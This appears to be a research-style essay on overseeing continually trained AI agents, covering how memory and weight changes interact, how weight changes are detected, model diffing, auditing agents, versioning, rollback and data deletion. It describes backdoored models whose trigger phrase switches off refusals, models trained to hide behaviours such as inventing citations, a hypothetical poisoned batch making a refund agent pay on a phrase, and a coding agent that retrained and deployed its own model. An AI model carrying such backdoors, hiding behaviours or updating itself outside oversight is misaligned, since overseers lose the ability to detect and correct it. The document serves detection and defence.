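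The search model that finds relevant memories has its own weights, which can also change. Goyal and Ray upgraded this model without changing the stored text. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5% when they rebuilt the whole search index for the new version. Rebuilding only half of the index raised accuracy to just 47.5%, and the system gave no error message. A crossed test should therefore use the same search model throughout, or treat it as another part to vary.

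### The "Layered Mutability" framework

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) makes a broader case against memory-only tests. He divides an agent into five layers: pretraining, alignment training (which shapes what a model will refuse), self-description, memory, and later changes to weights or adapters. The self-description is the standing part of the instructions that tells the agent what kind of assistant it is. Pretraining, alignment training and later updates all act on the weights, but the framework separates them because they happen at different times and different people control them.

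Tallam gives each layer a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how fast the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe one.

| Layer | μ | c | r | o | Score g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Alignment training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
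| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights or adapters | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values to illustrate the formula and did not measure them, but the ranking depends on them. If regular testing raised the observability of the weights from 0.15 to 0.30, their score would fall to 0.51, below the memory's 0.61. The table expresses an opinion precisely, but it isn't evidence that weights are harder to govern.

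The framework's more useful idea is what Tallam calls the ratchet problem. A change in one layer affects the others, so restoring that layer later may not restore the agent's behaviour. He measures this with the ratio

H = residual drift / total drift

H is 0 if restoring the layer brings back the old behaviour and 1 if restoring it has no effect. (Tallam adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In the shop's crossed test, restoring the January memory gives H = 3/13, or about 0.23.

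#### Restoring the self-description

In his first experiment, Tallam gave GPT-4.1-mini either a careful self-description or a decisive one that discouraged caveats. Under the decisive description, the agent received five messages from a user who wanted fast answers with few caveats, and it could store these messages in memory. It then answered five risky questions, such as what to do about a suspicious payment. A second model rated how strongly each answer showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7.

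| | No stored memory | With stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| Careful description | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Decisive description | 7.0 | 7.0 |

After Tallam restored the careful description and kept the memory, the rating was 5.4. It had originally risen 5 points, from 2.0 to 7.0, so 3.4 points, or 68% of the rise, remained.

The four conditions test each description with and without the memory. The memory added 3.4 points to the rating under the careful description. It added nothing under the decisive description because the rating was already at the top of the scale. If Tallam had tested the memory only under the decisive description, he would have found no effect, so a test of memory alone can miss even a change in the memory.

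The experiment is small, and the result has a simpler explanation than a ratchet. The stored messages asked for quick answers, and the agent may just have followed those requests. Tallam didn't build up a memory from the same messages under the careful description, so we can't tell whether the edited description affected what the agent stored.

#### A pilot with two models

Tallam then ran a pilot on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks, three repetitions and no judge. He measured the text distance between each answer and the same model's answer with the original description and no memory. He divided the distance after restoring the description by the distance with both the edited description and the memory. The average ratios were 0.784 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

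These look like strong residual drift, but Tallam didn't run the pilot with the description restored and the memory cleared. That run would have had the same input as the original agent, so it would have shown how much two answers normally differ when the input is the same. Tallam expects that difference to be close to zero, but the pilot compared each original answer only with itself, so it didn't test this. Some of the apparent drift could therefore be ordinary random variation.

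The memory in the pilot was also a fixed set of 50 general technical questions and answers, unrelated to the edited description. Adding any text of that length and style might have moved the answers just as far. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were further from the original after the description was restored (0.145) than with the edited description and no memory (0.130). Tallam accepts that the pilot can't separate lasting drift from a general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger study that includes a cleared memory and neutral filler text.

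*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) first tested its memory system with neutral contents as a control, then with what an agent had learned. The neutral version made no measurable difference on four models, so the paper could credit later gains to the learned contents.

Neither of Tallam's experiments changed any weights. The first gives modest evidence that memory can preserve a behaviour after someone restores the instructions. The claim that weights can likewise preserve a behaviour after someone restores the memory is based on analogy, although the ENGRAM results make it plausible.

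### When a memory test is enough

Testing memory alone is enough when the weights, instructions, tools and search model have all stayed the same. The shop's table then has only one row, with 2% for the January memory and 4% for June's, and the difference must come from the memory. A crossed test would take more work without adding information. This applies to many current agents, provided the operator can verify, rather than assume, that the weights are frozen.

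A memory test may also be enough for an urgent repair. If clearing the notes cuts unapproved refunds from 15% to 5%, the shop should probably clear them that afternoon, even though the result doesn't show how much the weights have contributed.

Conversely, testing only the weights can miss a change caused by memory. If the shop compared its January and June checkpoints using the January memory, it would find 2% and 5% and miss the 15% that customers encounter. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested lost nearly half its refusals through memory alone, so a comparison of checkpoints would have found no change. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in a simulated household. The agents stored experience only from harmless tasks, yet attacks on them soon succeeded more often. No model returned to its original level of safety, and in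 runs of more than 800 steps safety continued to decline.

The shop can save money by running the complete January and June agents first, and testing the mixed combinations only if the two differ. This would miss changes that cancel each other out. For instance, retraining might make the agent more willing to pay, while a new note reminds it to ask the manager. The overall rate would stay at 2% until someone deleted the note.

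## How changes in weights are detected

A crossed test needs both the old and the new weights, and someone has to suspect a change before running it. The changes a tester can detect depend mostly on their access to the model. If the shop with the refund agent rents its model from a provider, it sees only the text that comes back and may not know when the weights change. The provider can compare the saved files and look inside both models as they run.

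### With outputs only

To detect a change in weights, a tester who can only send requests to the agent has to keep everything else constant. They clear the agent's memory, fix the instructions and sampling settings, send a set of prompts and save the answers. Later they send the same prompts under the same conditions and test whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave this procedure a formal test. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they contain the same token. The distance between the old and new sets is then

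D = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 × mean k(old, new)

If two answers from the same version match at 12 positions on average, but an old answer and a new one match at only 10, then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. To find out whether this could be luck, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often D is at least 4.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. Training on code changed how a model continued Wikipedia paragraphs, so the test prompts don't have to resemble the training data. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 hosted versions of Llama models for less than a dollar each and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

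A dollar per audit is too much for hourly checks on hundreds of models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using the probabilities that a model calculates for the next token, which some providers return as logarithms. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token and save the log-probabilities. After ten requests to each version, they average the values for each token i and calculate

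S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(new) − āᵢ(old)|

where n is the number of tokens. Shuffling again shows whether S is larger than chance would produce. They compared this method with two others on 290 altered copies of five small models. The accuracy score (AUC) is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing.

| | What the test compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
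|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality test | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |
| Algebra questions | Share of correct answers to 100 questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Log-probabilities | One token after the prompt "x" | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The log-probability method detected changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods struggled to detect adapter training. After one step on one small model, an adapter had moved the weights about 3,000 times less than full training had. The log-probability method also works only if the provider returns log-probabilities, which only 23% of the hosted models that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did.

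Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, manage without them. They look for "border inputs", prompts on which the model's two likeliest next tokens are tied. If an update opens a gap Δ between the two tokens' scores, the model picks the leading one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

where τ is the temperature. With a tie, p is 50%. Suppose an update opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 50.25%, and nobody would notice. At 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces one.

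One method finds border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping any that produce more than one answer. Sampling five of these prompts three times each gave an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The model equality test reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same price. The search found at least one border input for 78% of 131 hosted models.

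Both methods have found apparent changes in live services. The log-probability study flagged 37 changes across 189 hosted models over about four months, but no provider confirmed any of them. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. The border-input method detected changes in 8 of 53 hosted models over 23 days. One matches a public changelog, which shows that the provider Together AI replaced a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer one twice the size.

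Such an alarm is useful to the shop, which doesn't know when its provider retrains. A developer that retrains every five hours would probably set it off at nearly every checkpoint and learn nothing. The developer could instead compare the live service with the checkpoint it meant to deploy, to confirm that customers are getting the right one.

### What can imitate a weight change

An output test can raise an alarm even when the weights have not changed, for example after a change to the model's hidden instructions. Chauvin and colleagues recount that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the Grok model with altered hidden instructions. The company behind Grok blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

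A request routed to a different model or a misconfigured server can also look like retraining. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a commercial product may contain several models behind one name, along with filters, web search and an undisclosed method of choosing tokens. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and took weeks to detect.

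Rounding can also make a model's outputs vary. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it kept three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would leave 100, but adding the two 0.4s first would give 101. On a shared server, the order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. Repeated sampling averages out these fluctuations, but it doesn't help when the provider permanently moves to new chips or software, because that shifts the average itself.

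Michaelov and colleagues conclude that outsiders currently have no reliable way to attribute a closed system's behaviour to the model inside it. That seems right, so the shop should treat an alarm as a reason to question its provider. The provider can investigate further by rerunning the old checkpoint on today's hardware with today's instructions. If the old checkpoint's answers also differ from the ones it originally gave, a change in weights probably isn't the cause.

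A tester who has a trusted copy of the weights can also remove most of the randomness by fixing the sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) compares outputs generated with the same seed. Two runs with the same weights and seed should produce nearly the same tokens, which means that far fewer outputs can pass as the approved model's than in a test that compares only distributions.

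### With the files

A developer can start by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short strings calculated from the files that store the weights. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, and changing a single weight produces an unrelated string. Reading the file takes most of the time. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, which takes under two and a half minutes to read at a gigabyte per second.

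If two weight files have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. Different hashes show only that the files differ, because altering one weight, retraining the whole model and saving the same weights in another format all produce an unrelated string. Hashing each layer separately shows which layers changed, but not how the change affects the model's behaviour.

The hash of a continually trained model is supposed to change, so it is useful to compare it with a list of approved checkpoints. In Irregular's experiment, where a coding agent retrained and deployed the model it ran on, this check would have detected the new version, provided the agent couldn't edit the list. The check wouldn't detect updates that leave the released file unchanged.

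With both files open, the developer can subtract the old weights from the new and measure the size of the difference:

‖Δθ‖ = √( Σ (θ_new − θ_old)² )

A small distance doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, because behaviour is much more sensitive to some weights than to others. Suppose a model has just two weights, and its probability of refusing a request changes 20 times as fast as the first weight and 0.1 times as fast as the second. Lowering the first by 0.01 cuts refusals by 20 percentage points, while lowering the second by 0.01 cuts them by 0.1 points. The distance is 0.01 in both cases. In the border-input study, Chauvin and colleagues similarly prove that, for small updates, how well even the best possible output test performs depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

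A large distance between two sets of weights can also be harmless. Swapping two artificial neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, would change many weights but none of the model's answers.

The direction of the difference is therefore worth examining. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the difference ΔW for one layer's weight matrix and split it into separate patterns, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

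ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output, and σᵢ is how strongly the update acts along it. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They then run the new model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, line up with each direction. They flag any later input whose activations line up with a direction to a degree outside the recorded range.

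Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models with backdoors, where a secret trigger phrase switches off refusals. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered replies, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, where the trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", it flagged only 67%. They think those words were common enough in the ordinary conversations to count as normal.

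The method needs a lot of ordinary traffic. The latest of n conversations has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low along any one direction, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For a 32-layer model, which has 1,280 directions, this bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. Since each update changes the directions, the developer might have to measure the normal ranges again each time. A service as busy as Cursor's could perhaps do this within five hours, but a small developer couldn't.

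Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for unknown changes. They ran a million transcripts through three popular models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that lined up most strongly with each direction. The descriptions suggested that Qwen 2.5 had been trained heavily on emoji. When Zhong and Raghunathan checked, Qwen used emoji in 50% of suitable replies, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. However, this kind of audit can find only behaviour that appears in the transcripts, so it would miss a backdoor if nobody had typed the trigger phrase.

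### With internal activations

A developer can also give the old and new models the same text and compare their activations directly, which researchers call model diffing. In their paper *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) do this with text that has nothing to do with the training:

1. They give both models 10,000 passages from the web.
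2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtract the old model's activations in the middle layer from the new model's.
3. They average the differences over all the passages.
4. They translate the average into words, by inserting it into the model and seeing which tokens become likely.
5. They add a magnified copy of it to the new model's activations while it answers everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

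For token position j and N passages, the average difference is

δⱼ = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ hⱼ_new(xᵢ) − hⱼ_old(xᵢ) ]

where h stands for the activations and xᵢ for a passage. Differences that depend on a particular passage mostly cancel out, leaving whatever the update adds regardless of the subject.

The method worked on a model that had acquired a preference for cats through training on lists of numbers. The translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the difference was magnified, the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

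Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an investigating agent built on GPT-5, which could also ask both models five questions. Across 33 narrowly trained models, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions.

The traces fade when the training data are varied. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grade never rose above the grade for naming the general topic. Broad training that turns a raw model into an assistant left little or no trace. Training a model on all its users' sessions is probably more like this broad training than like the cat experiment, so finding no trace would be only weak evidence that nothing had changed. The method should work better when a single customer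 or an attacker dominates a batch of data.

Persona vectors are more targeted. A persona vector v is a direction in the activations associated with a trait such as flattery, and v · δ estimates how far an update has moved the model along that direction. The calculation takes little enough compute to repeat at every checkpoint, but it covers only traits for which someone has built a vector.

### With an investigating agent

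Measurements like these still need interpreting, and developers increasingly give that job to another AI agent. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, then trained all 56 further not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions a model at length and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if another model judges at least one guess to be right.

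With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model writes many opening passages, and the model being tested continues them as plain text outside the usual chat format. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Those models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been explicitly penalised for confessing. Continual training also uses conversations, but normally without pressure to hide what the model has learned.

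The agent was good at finding behaviour that shows up in most replies, such as flattery, but poor at finding behaviour that depends on who is asking. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. But when a tool made the model write users' messages itself, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

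The agent sometimes failed even when it had good evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations described its steadily growing enthusiasm, but the agent misread this as flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could also create false leads. One tool adjusts a model's activations to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent spent its time on these confessions, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

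The benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model, because every test model had something to find and the scoring didn't penalise nine wrong guesses out of ten. A developer who wants to rely on such an agent should also run it on pairs of identical checkpoints and count how often it reports a difference.

### Checking whether refusal mechanisms survive

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests checking whether a model still has the internal mechanisms that make it refuse harmful requests, rather than testing whether it still refuses them. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features responsible for refusal, a developer could check those after every batch of updates without searching through a vast range of prompts. The check might also give early warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model fails a behavioural test. The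 main objection, which the initiative acknowledges, is that current tools describe a fixed model and nobody has mature methods for following a mechanism as it changes.

The evidence on this objection is mixed. *Watch the Weights* and the work on narrow training both compare two versions of a model, so some tools can already handle one update. Minder and colleagues cite earlier findings that certain behavioural directions stay the same when a raw model is trained into an assistant. Zhong and Raghunathan showed that directions can control refusal as well as accompany it. They raised the success rate of attacks on one safety-trained model from 9.6% to 82.1% by removing selected directions from its activations and adding a short prefix to the prompt.

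On the other hand, fine-tuning changed one small Gemma model so much that restoring the old activations along almost any direction disrupted it. That was after a single round of training, whereas a continually trained agent might go through hundreds, so a refusal feature mapped in January might mean little in June. Refusal may also be spread across many directions. In Llama 3.1, automatic descriptions of 67 separate directions mentioned refusals, though this doesn't show that all of them cause the model to refuse.

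A mechanism check can go wrong in two ways. It can raise a false alarm if the model still refuses just as reliably but through a different mechanism. It can also miss a loss of refusal if the old mechanism is intact but a change elsewhere stops the model from using it. For now, these checks make most sense as an addition to refusal tests. No experiment has yet followed a refusal mechanism through a long series of updates to see whether it weakens before the model starts refusing less reliably.

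### Cheap checks first

When a new checkpoint arrives every five hours, a developer can't investigate each one in depth. A workable routine would be to run the first four checks below on every update and the last two only after an alarm.

1. Compare the hash of the deployed files with the list of approved checkpoints. This takes minutes and catches weights that nobody authorised.
2. Compare log-probabilities from the live service with those from the approved checkpoint, run in-house. A mismatch suggests a routing error, a stray adapter or altered instructions.
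3. Clear the memory and run a fixed set of behavioural tests, including refusals, with alarm thresholds that allow for the number of checkpoints.
4. Measure the weight difference and the activation difference from the last version that someone assessed, and raise an alarm if either is unusual compared with past updates. The activation check needs only the first five tokens of 10,000 passages, or 50,000 tokens per model.
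5. After an alarm, give an investigating agent access to both versions and the activation results. Sixteen runs of the length used in *AuditBench* would have the agent write about 400,000 tokens.
6. If the agent finds a plausible change, confirm it with a direct behavioural test, then run a crossed test to see whether the memory contributes.

The developer should also send some updates to the investigating agent without an alarm, since an adapter trained on varied data could pass all four low-compute checks. Investigating every checkpoint would take about 700 million tokens a year, compared with about 21 million for one checkpoint a week.

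## What a version means when weights keep changing

Comparing a new checkpoint with the last version someone assessed requires a copy of the older version that still runs and agreement on what counts as a version. Neither is difficult when a developer releases a model twice a year and freezes it in between, but both are when the weights change several times a day.

### Three meanings of "same version"

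Two agents might be called the same version because their files are identical, because their behaviour matches within a stated tolerance, or because they have the same product name. With frozen weights, all three are usually true at once, but under continual training some can be true while others are not.

Suppose the provider retrains the shop's refund agent on delivery questions. The agent's files change, but its name and the way it handles refunds stay exactly the same.

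Now suppose an attacker slips a few examples into the next batch of training data, and the agent learns to pay any refund request that contains a certain phrase. The files' hash changes, as it did after the harmless update, so comparing hashes doesn't show which update is harmful. Ordinary refund tests still pass because they don't include the phrase.

Finally, suppose the provider gives a new checkpoint to a tenth of its customers while the rest stay on the old one. Two customers can then use the same product name on the same afternoon and get answers from different weights.

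| | Identical files | Behaviour within tolerance | Same product name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless retraining | Different version | Same version | Same version |
| Tiny harmful update | Different version | Same version, unless the tests cover the change | Same version |
| One name, two checkpoints | Two versions | One or two, depending on the tests | One version |

The shop needs identical files if it wants to find out why the agent paid a particular refund in March. To decide whether to accept an update, it needs to know about behaviour, since nearly every update changes the files. The product name is no help with either. (Whether the law treats a changed model as a new one is a separate question.)

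A tolerance is useful only if someone has written it down. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers of hosted models set their own rules with measurable thresholds, because providers don't publish a behavioural specification to test against. For the shop, one rule might be that the agent pays no more than 1% of unapproved requests. The limit should be fixed, not set relative to the previous version, because small changes between versions can add up.

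### What a version record must contain

Identical weights alone don't guarantee the same agent. To run the January agent again, the shop and its provider need:

- the main weights and any adapters
- a snapshot of the memory, including its search index and the search model that built it
- the instructions, and the tools with their versions and permissions
- the serving software, hardware, numerical precision and sampling settings

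To repeat or resume the training, the provider also needs:

- the training data in the order the model received them, including the rewards
- the training code and its settings
- the optimiser state, which includes running averages of past gradients that help set the next change to each weight
- the random seeds

The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds approval policies to the record. These matter for the shop because an agent that can pay refunds without asking the manager is more dangerous than an otherwise identical agent that must ask.

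*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes such a record for a four-billion-parameter model that trains on problems it generates itself. Each release has a manifest that lists its parent release, datasets, training settings, test results and licence terms, and the system won't overwrite an existing release. The name customers use is a separate pointer to the live release. It moves to a candidate release only if the live release is still the one the candidate was tested against, so a candidate tested against Monday's model can't replace Tuesday's by mistake.

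### Why a training log may not reproduce the weights

A developer who saves only the training log often cannot rebuild old weights from it later, even if the log is complete.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Rounding can make the weights of two runs differ in the last digit after one step, and later steps can enlarge that difference. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates the attempts it learns from. A tiny difference in the weights may change one word of an attempt, which changes the rest of the attempt, its reward and the next update.

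Live training also makes a version harder to rebuild, because the training data include people's reactions to what the model did. If the rebuilt model gives a bookkeeper a slightly different invoice from the original, nobody knows how she would have responded. The log must therefore contain the full original sessions, not just the requests that began them.

In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model twice on 10,000 invented facts, using the same configuration and seed. The model recalled about 41% of the facts after one run and about 35% after the other. In another comparison, the same code and seed gave results 2.9 points apart on two different graphics cards. These are single comparisons of recall, not of the weights themselves, but a 6-point gap is hard to reconcile with identical weights.

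To rebuild old weights exactly from the training log, developers can force more of the arithmetic to run in a fixed order, which usually slows the computation. This works only while they keep the same hardware and software and every user's data. If they remove one person's sessions from the log, they can no longer rebuild the old weights exactly. The log still helps explain where a behaviour came from, but anyone who wants to run an old version should save its weights.

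### The cost of keeping every checkpoint

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. At Cursor's five-hour target, or about 1,750 checkpoints a year, full copies would fill:

1,750 × 2 TB = 3,500 TB, or 3.5 petabytes

These figures cover only the weights. AdamW, a common optimiser, keeps two extra numbers for each weight, typically at four bytes each, and many developers also keep a four-byte master copy of each weight during training. Saving all three would add 12 terabytes to each checkpoint and 21 petabytes to the yearly total.

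It takes less space to store one full copy and then only the differences. These can be very small in reinforcement learning, where each step barely moves the weights. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which describes a system for sending updated weights between machines, explains that rounding erases most of the changes. In the common two-byte format, a weight near 0.5 can only take values about 0.004 apart, so if a training step moves it by a millionth, the saved value stays the same. The paper cites an earlier report where the differences averaged 1.98% of a checkpoint of about a terabyte. At that rate, a year of differences for the trillion-parameter model would take about 70 terabytes.

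That figure is optimistic because a five-hour cycle may contain many training steps, and other kinds of training change more of the weights. *ULPack* (2026) reports that an existing lossless method needed 68% of the full size to store the difference between GPT-2 and a version trained to follow instructions. At 68%, the yearly total would be about 2.4 petabytes.

Rounding can also leave some of what the model has learned out of the saved file. The master copy records each change of a millionth, and these may eventually add up to a change visible in the saved file. Two checkpoints with identical two-byte weights can therefore diverge when training resumes.

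*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) stores each checkpoint as its difference from the previous one, so one missing file makes all later checkpoints unrecoverable. Saving a full copy every week would limit the loss to a week of checkpoints and add about 104 terabytes of storage a year.

Some methods save space by storing an approximation. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, keep only whether each weight rose or fell, plus a scale for each row or column. For K versions of a model of size M, each with a difference compressed to a fraction ρ of the full size, *D-QRELO* (2026) gives the total as

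(1 + ρK) × M

With one bit per weight instead of 16, ρ is about 1/16 and the yearly total is about 220 terabytes. That is more than the exact differences would need if only 2% of each checkpoint changed. The rebuilt weights are also slightly wrong. They may behave like the originals on most tasks, but an investigator looking for a rare fault couldn't be sure that the compression had preserved it.

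The table compares these options for the trillion-parameter model, assuming an adapter is 1% of the size of the main weights. Under selective retention, the developer keeps every checkpoint for a week and then one a week for a year.

| | Storage for a year | What can become irrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 3.5 PB | The training state, unless saved separately |
| Exact differences and weekly full copies | 0.17 to 2.5 PB | Up to a week of checkpoints if one difference is lost |
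| One-bit differences | About 0.22 PB | The exact weights of every version except the base |
| Adapters on a fixed base | About 0.04 PB | Every version, if the base is lost |
| Selective retention | About 0.17 PB | Most of the checkpoints that customers used |

Adapters take the least storage, but they limit training to what a small set of added weights can learn. Selective retention is the most likely to hinder an investigation. If a customer complains in June about a refund from March, the shop can test only the nearest weekly checkpoint, which may not have the fault. Storing the exact differences between versions, along with regular full copies, seems best for a large developer whose updates are small. A developer that discards checkpoints should at least keep their test results.

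### Why rollback is harder than loading old weights

Rollback can be almost instant. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, it moves the product name back to the parent release. This restores the weights but not the agent's memory, which may have changed in the meantime.

In the shop's crossed test, loading the January weights while keeping the June memory cut the rate of unapproved refunds from 15% to 4%, still double January's 2%. In this setup, the January model reads notes that a newer model wrote, and some may describe tools or procedures that didn't exist in January. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on software development, recommends rolling back the whole recorded configuration, including search indexes, instead of the model alone.

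Restoring the January memory as well would bring the rate back to 2%, but it would also erase five months of addresses, orders and promises to customers. The shop could try to keep these facts and remove only the lessons about how to behave, though a note such as "Ms Ortiz likes things settled quickly" is partly a fact and partly a lesson. Rollback also doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, makes this point about forecasts that other departments have already used, and requires a correction that identifies the affected versions. The shop would similarly have to find the refunds that the faulty version paid.

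#### Losing later improvements

Suppose a fault enters the weights on 3 May and the provider discovers it on 1 June. Returning to the last good checkpoint discards about 140 later ones and everything useful learned since. The provider could retrain from that checkpoint without the faulty batch, but the later sessions came from a model that already had the fault, so training on them may reintroduce it. The retrained model would also be a new version that needs its own tests.

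Testing before release avoids some of this. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) compared a release gate with a rollback rule on robot skills. Before release, the gate ran the old and new versions for 30 trials each and rejected the new one if its average reward was more than 10% lower. The rollback rule released every new version, then restored the previous one if performance fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. The faults in the experiment lowered reward by 16 to 36%, so the gate was almost certain to catch them, as the paper acknowledges.

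Slow drift would defeat both rules. If each version were 5% worse than the last, every one would pass the gate. Performance would never be more than about 10% below the recent median, so the rollback rule wouldn't trigger either. After 20 updates, the robot would have lost almost two-thirds of its original performance.

#### Deleting a user's data

Suppose a customer asks the shop to delete everything it holds about her. The shop can remove her notes from memory, but her data may also have affected at least three other things: the running agent, the current weights and the old checkpoints.

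In the experiments in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting a stored record from a running agent left the record's value in the agent's answers, summary, plan and cache. Recomputing the steps that depended on the record removed the value as completely as a full reset did, and processed about a ninth as many tokens.

*Agentic Unlearning* measured how much information stays in the weights. A medical agent originally answered 89.3% of the questions that the researchers wanted it to forget correctly. It still answered 85.7% after they deleted the answers from memory alone, 74.3% after they changed only the weights, and 73.0% after they changed both. A good medical model can often answer exam questions like these without having seen them, so the remaining 73% doesn't mean that most of the data survived. The final agent answered 92.5% of comparable questions that it had never seen. Its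 much lower score on the "forgotten" ones suggests that the method suppressed the answers rather than returning the model to a state in which it never learned them.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent may use its tools to look up the forgotten information again. In their tests, models that had supposedly forgotten a fact made up an answer instead of declining. A team that checked only whether the model had stopped giving the true answer would miss these made-up answers.

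Rollback can also undo a deletion. If the shop restores a memory snapshot from before the customer's request, her notes return. *Agentic Unlearning* keeps a permanent list of deleted records and blocks them whenever the agent searches its memory. The list would also protect against restored snapshots if the shop stored it separately from them.

A customer's data is harder to remove from weights than from memory. If the provider trained on her sessions in January and she requests deletion in June, each of the 700 or so checkpoints made in between may carry some trace of those sessions. Deleting the checkpoints would remove versions that the provider might need for a rollback or an investigation. The provider could instead keep them in restricted storage and never serve them again, but they would still contain whatever the model had learned from her.

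### In-Cell Learning: new weights, same file

Liu and colleagues propose a way to update a model without changing its released file. Developers often publish weights in a compressed, four-bit form. Each weight becomes one of 16 codes, and each block of weights shares a scale that converts the codes back into numbers. Many original values round to the same code, so a weight can move within a small range, or cell, without changing its code.

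Suppose the available values are 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the file stores a weight as 0.1. Anything between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1. Training can therefore move the weight to 0.13, and anyone who rounds it again gets the code in the original file. For each weight, the method calculates

w = ŵ + M × tanh(s × z)

where ŵ is the released value, M is the distance to the nearer edge of the cell (less a small safety margin), s is a fixed constant and z is what the training adjusts. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave its cell however long the training runs.

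The codes and scales in the released file stay fixed, but the weights the model uses to answer change. A separate file holds the information needed to calculate those weights. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the released codes take up 12.2 gigabytes and the separate file takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes. Discarding the separate file restores the original model exactly.

In the main tests, published models learned 83 to 99% of a set of real facts through this method. Liu and colleagues checked the codes after every update and found them unchanged, except for one weight out of 1.4 billion in each of two long sequences of updates.

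#### What the certification claim establishes

The method is appealing in practice because test reports and safety reviews often refer to one exact file. If that file never changes, an outsider can confirm that the reviewed model is still available and that each update is a separate addition the operator can remove.

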